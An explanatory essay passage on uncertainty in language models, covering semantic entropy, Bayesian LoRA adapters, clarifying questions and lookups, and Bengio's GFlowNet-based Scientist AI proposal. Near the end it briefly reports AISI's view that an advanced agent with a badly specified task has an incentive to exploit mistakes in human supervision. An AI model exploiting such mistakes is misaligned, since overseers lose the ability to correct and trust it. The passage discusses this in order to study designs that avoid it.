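When a model writes its own answers, differences in wording can look like uncertainty about the answer, a problem the multiple-choice tests avoid. Suppose two adapters always give Paris as the capital of France, but one writes "Paris" 90% of the time and "It's Paris" 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. The mutual information over these strings is 0.53 bits, which looks like substantial ignorance, but over meanings it is zero because both adapters always give the same answer.

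If each adapter instead used both wordings equally often, the strings would have 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. Variation in wording can therefore count as either kind, depending on whether it occurs within each adapter or between adapters. Liang and colleagues also note that a difference between two sentences can count as epistemic when we compare strings and as aleatoric when we compare meanings.

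Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would fix both cases. With ten adapters and ten answers from each, this requires generating 100 answers per question, and an error in the grouping would look like disagreement between the adapters. Wang and colleagues list text generation as an area where BLoB needs further study. Ou and colleagues' survey lists evaluations of calibration for BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and ensembles of adapters, but no evaluations of how well these methods rank answers by reliability.

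### When a model can ask or look something up

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the museum opens, without saying which museum. More training data wouldn't reveal which one the user means, so the standard definition makes this uncertainty aleatoric, or irreducible. Yet the assistant can remove it by asking. If the user names a museum whose hours have changed since the assistant was trained, no amount of older training data could have supplied the new hours, but the assistant can look them up.

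Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what the assistant can do. Asking a question or searching the web adds an input, just as measuring ear length did when weight alone could not separate cats from small dogs. An assistant can choose new inputs during a conversation, whereas a classifier's inputs are normally fixed before it makes a prediction. Michael Kirchhof and colleagues argued in 2025 that the two traditional categories fit such systems poorly. Liang and colleagues count that paper among several that criticise the Bayesian definitions for language models and call for new definitions.

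Ou and colleagues classify uncertainty by whether it comes from the input, the weights, the token probabilities or the procedure that picks tokens. If an answer changes when we rephrase the question, the input is a likely source of the uncertainty, and asking for clarification may help more than adding another adapter. Liang and colleagues connect uncertainty to actions such as declining to answer, checking the answer against a document, asking the user and reviewing the reasoning.

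New categories of uncertainty don't make the estimates accurate. A system that doesn't detect an ambiguity, like the models that Goloburda and colleagues tested, won't ask about it.

### Whether large models need Bayesian deep learning

Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that Bayesian deep learning is needed in the age of large-scale AI. The best argument for this view comes from specialised models. If a hospital has labels for only a hundred scans, many adapters will fit them, but ordinary fine-tuning returns only one. A fitted temperature can correct that adapter's average confidence but can't show which kinds of scan the hundred examples don't cover. Fitting the temperature also requires holding out some of the labels, whereas Laplace-LoRA can choose its prior variance from the training data alone. The active learning results suggest that a posterior over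 adapters can help decide which scan an expert should label next.

The case for redefining the problem is stronger for general assistants. Much of an assistant's uncertainty comes from vague requests, outdated facts and gaps in its pretraining, and a posterior over adapters doesn't represent any of these. Many providers also keep the weights private, so their customers can't apply these methods. On current evidence, Bayesian adapters are worth trying when a developer controls the model and labels are scarce. If the developer only needs calibration, dividing the logits by a single temperature may work just as well and is worth checking first.

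### Uncertainty about explanations

Another approach applies Bayesian methods to possible explanations of the data rather than to the model's weights. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as part of a design called Scientist AI. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, describes it as a possible path to safe superintelligence. The system would assign probabilities to natural-language statements about the causes of its observations. People could then look up the probability it assigns to a statement, whereas a model trained to imitate text tends to produce what a person would say.

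The proposal also changes how the system learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the output with the highest reward, so a model can end up always answering "Paris". Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build an output step by step and are trained to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward for an explanation is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it, these target probabilities equal the posterior probabilities of the explanations.

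In the earlier example where every cat sits on a sofa, the label "cat" could depend on the animal's ears or on the sofa. If these two explanations have rewards of 0.03 and 0.01, the system should produce the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. For a dog on a sofa, it would report a 25% chance that the label is "cat", and a person could read the reason for the uncertainty. Many settings of a network's weights could express the sofa rule, but here it is a single hypothesis whose prior probability researchers could lower directly.

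AISI expects an advanced agent with a badly specified task to have an incentive to exploit mistakes in human supervision. The Scientist AI proposal is meant to avoid this both by tracking the system's uncertainty and by limiting how people deploy it.

The design still has major open problems, including how to choose a language for the hypotheses and a prior that treats related statements consistently. AISI cites work that uses a GFlowNet to update a prior over decision trees, which are far simpler than explanations in ordinary language. It also notes that nobody knows how to check efficiently whether a trained GFlowNet samples in the right proportions, because the correct distribution is hard to sample from. The network that proposes explanations could therefore miss an important one and still assign high confidence to the rest.
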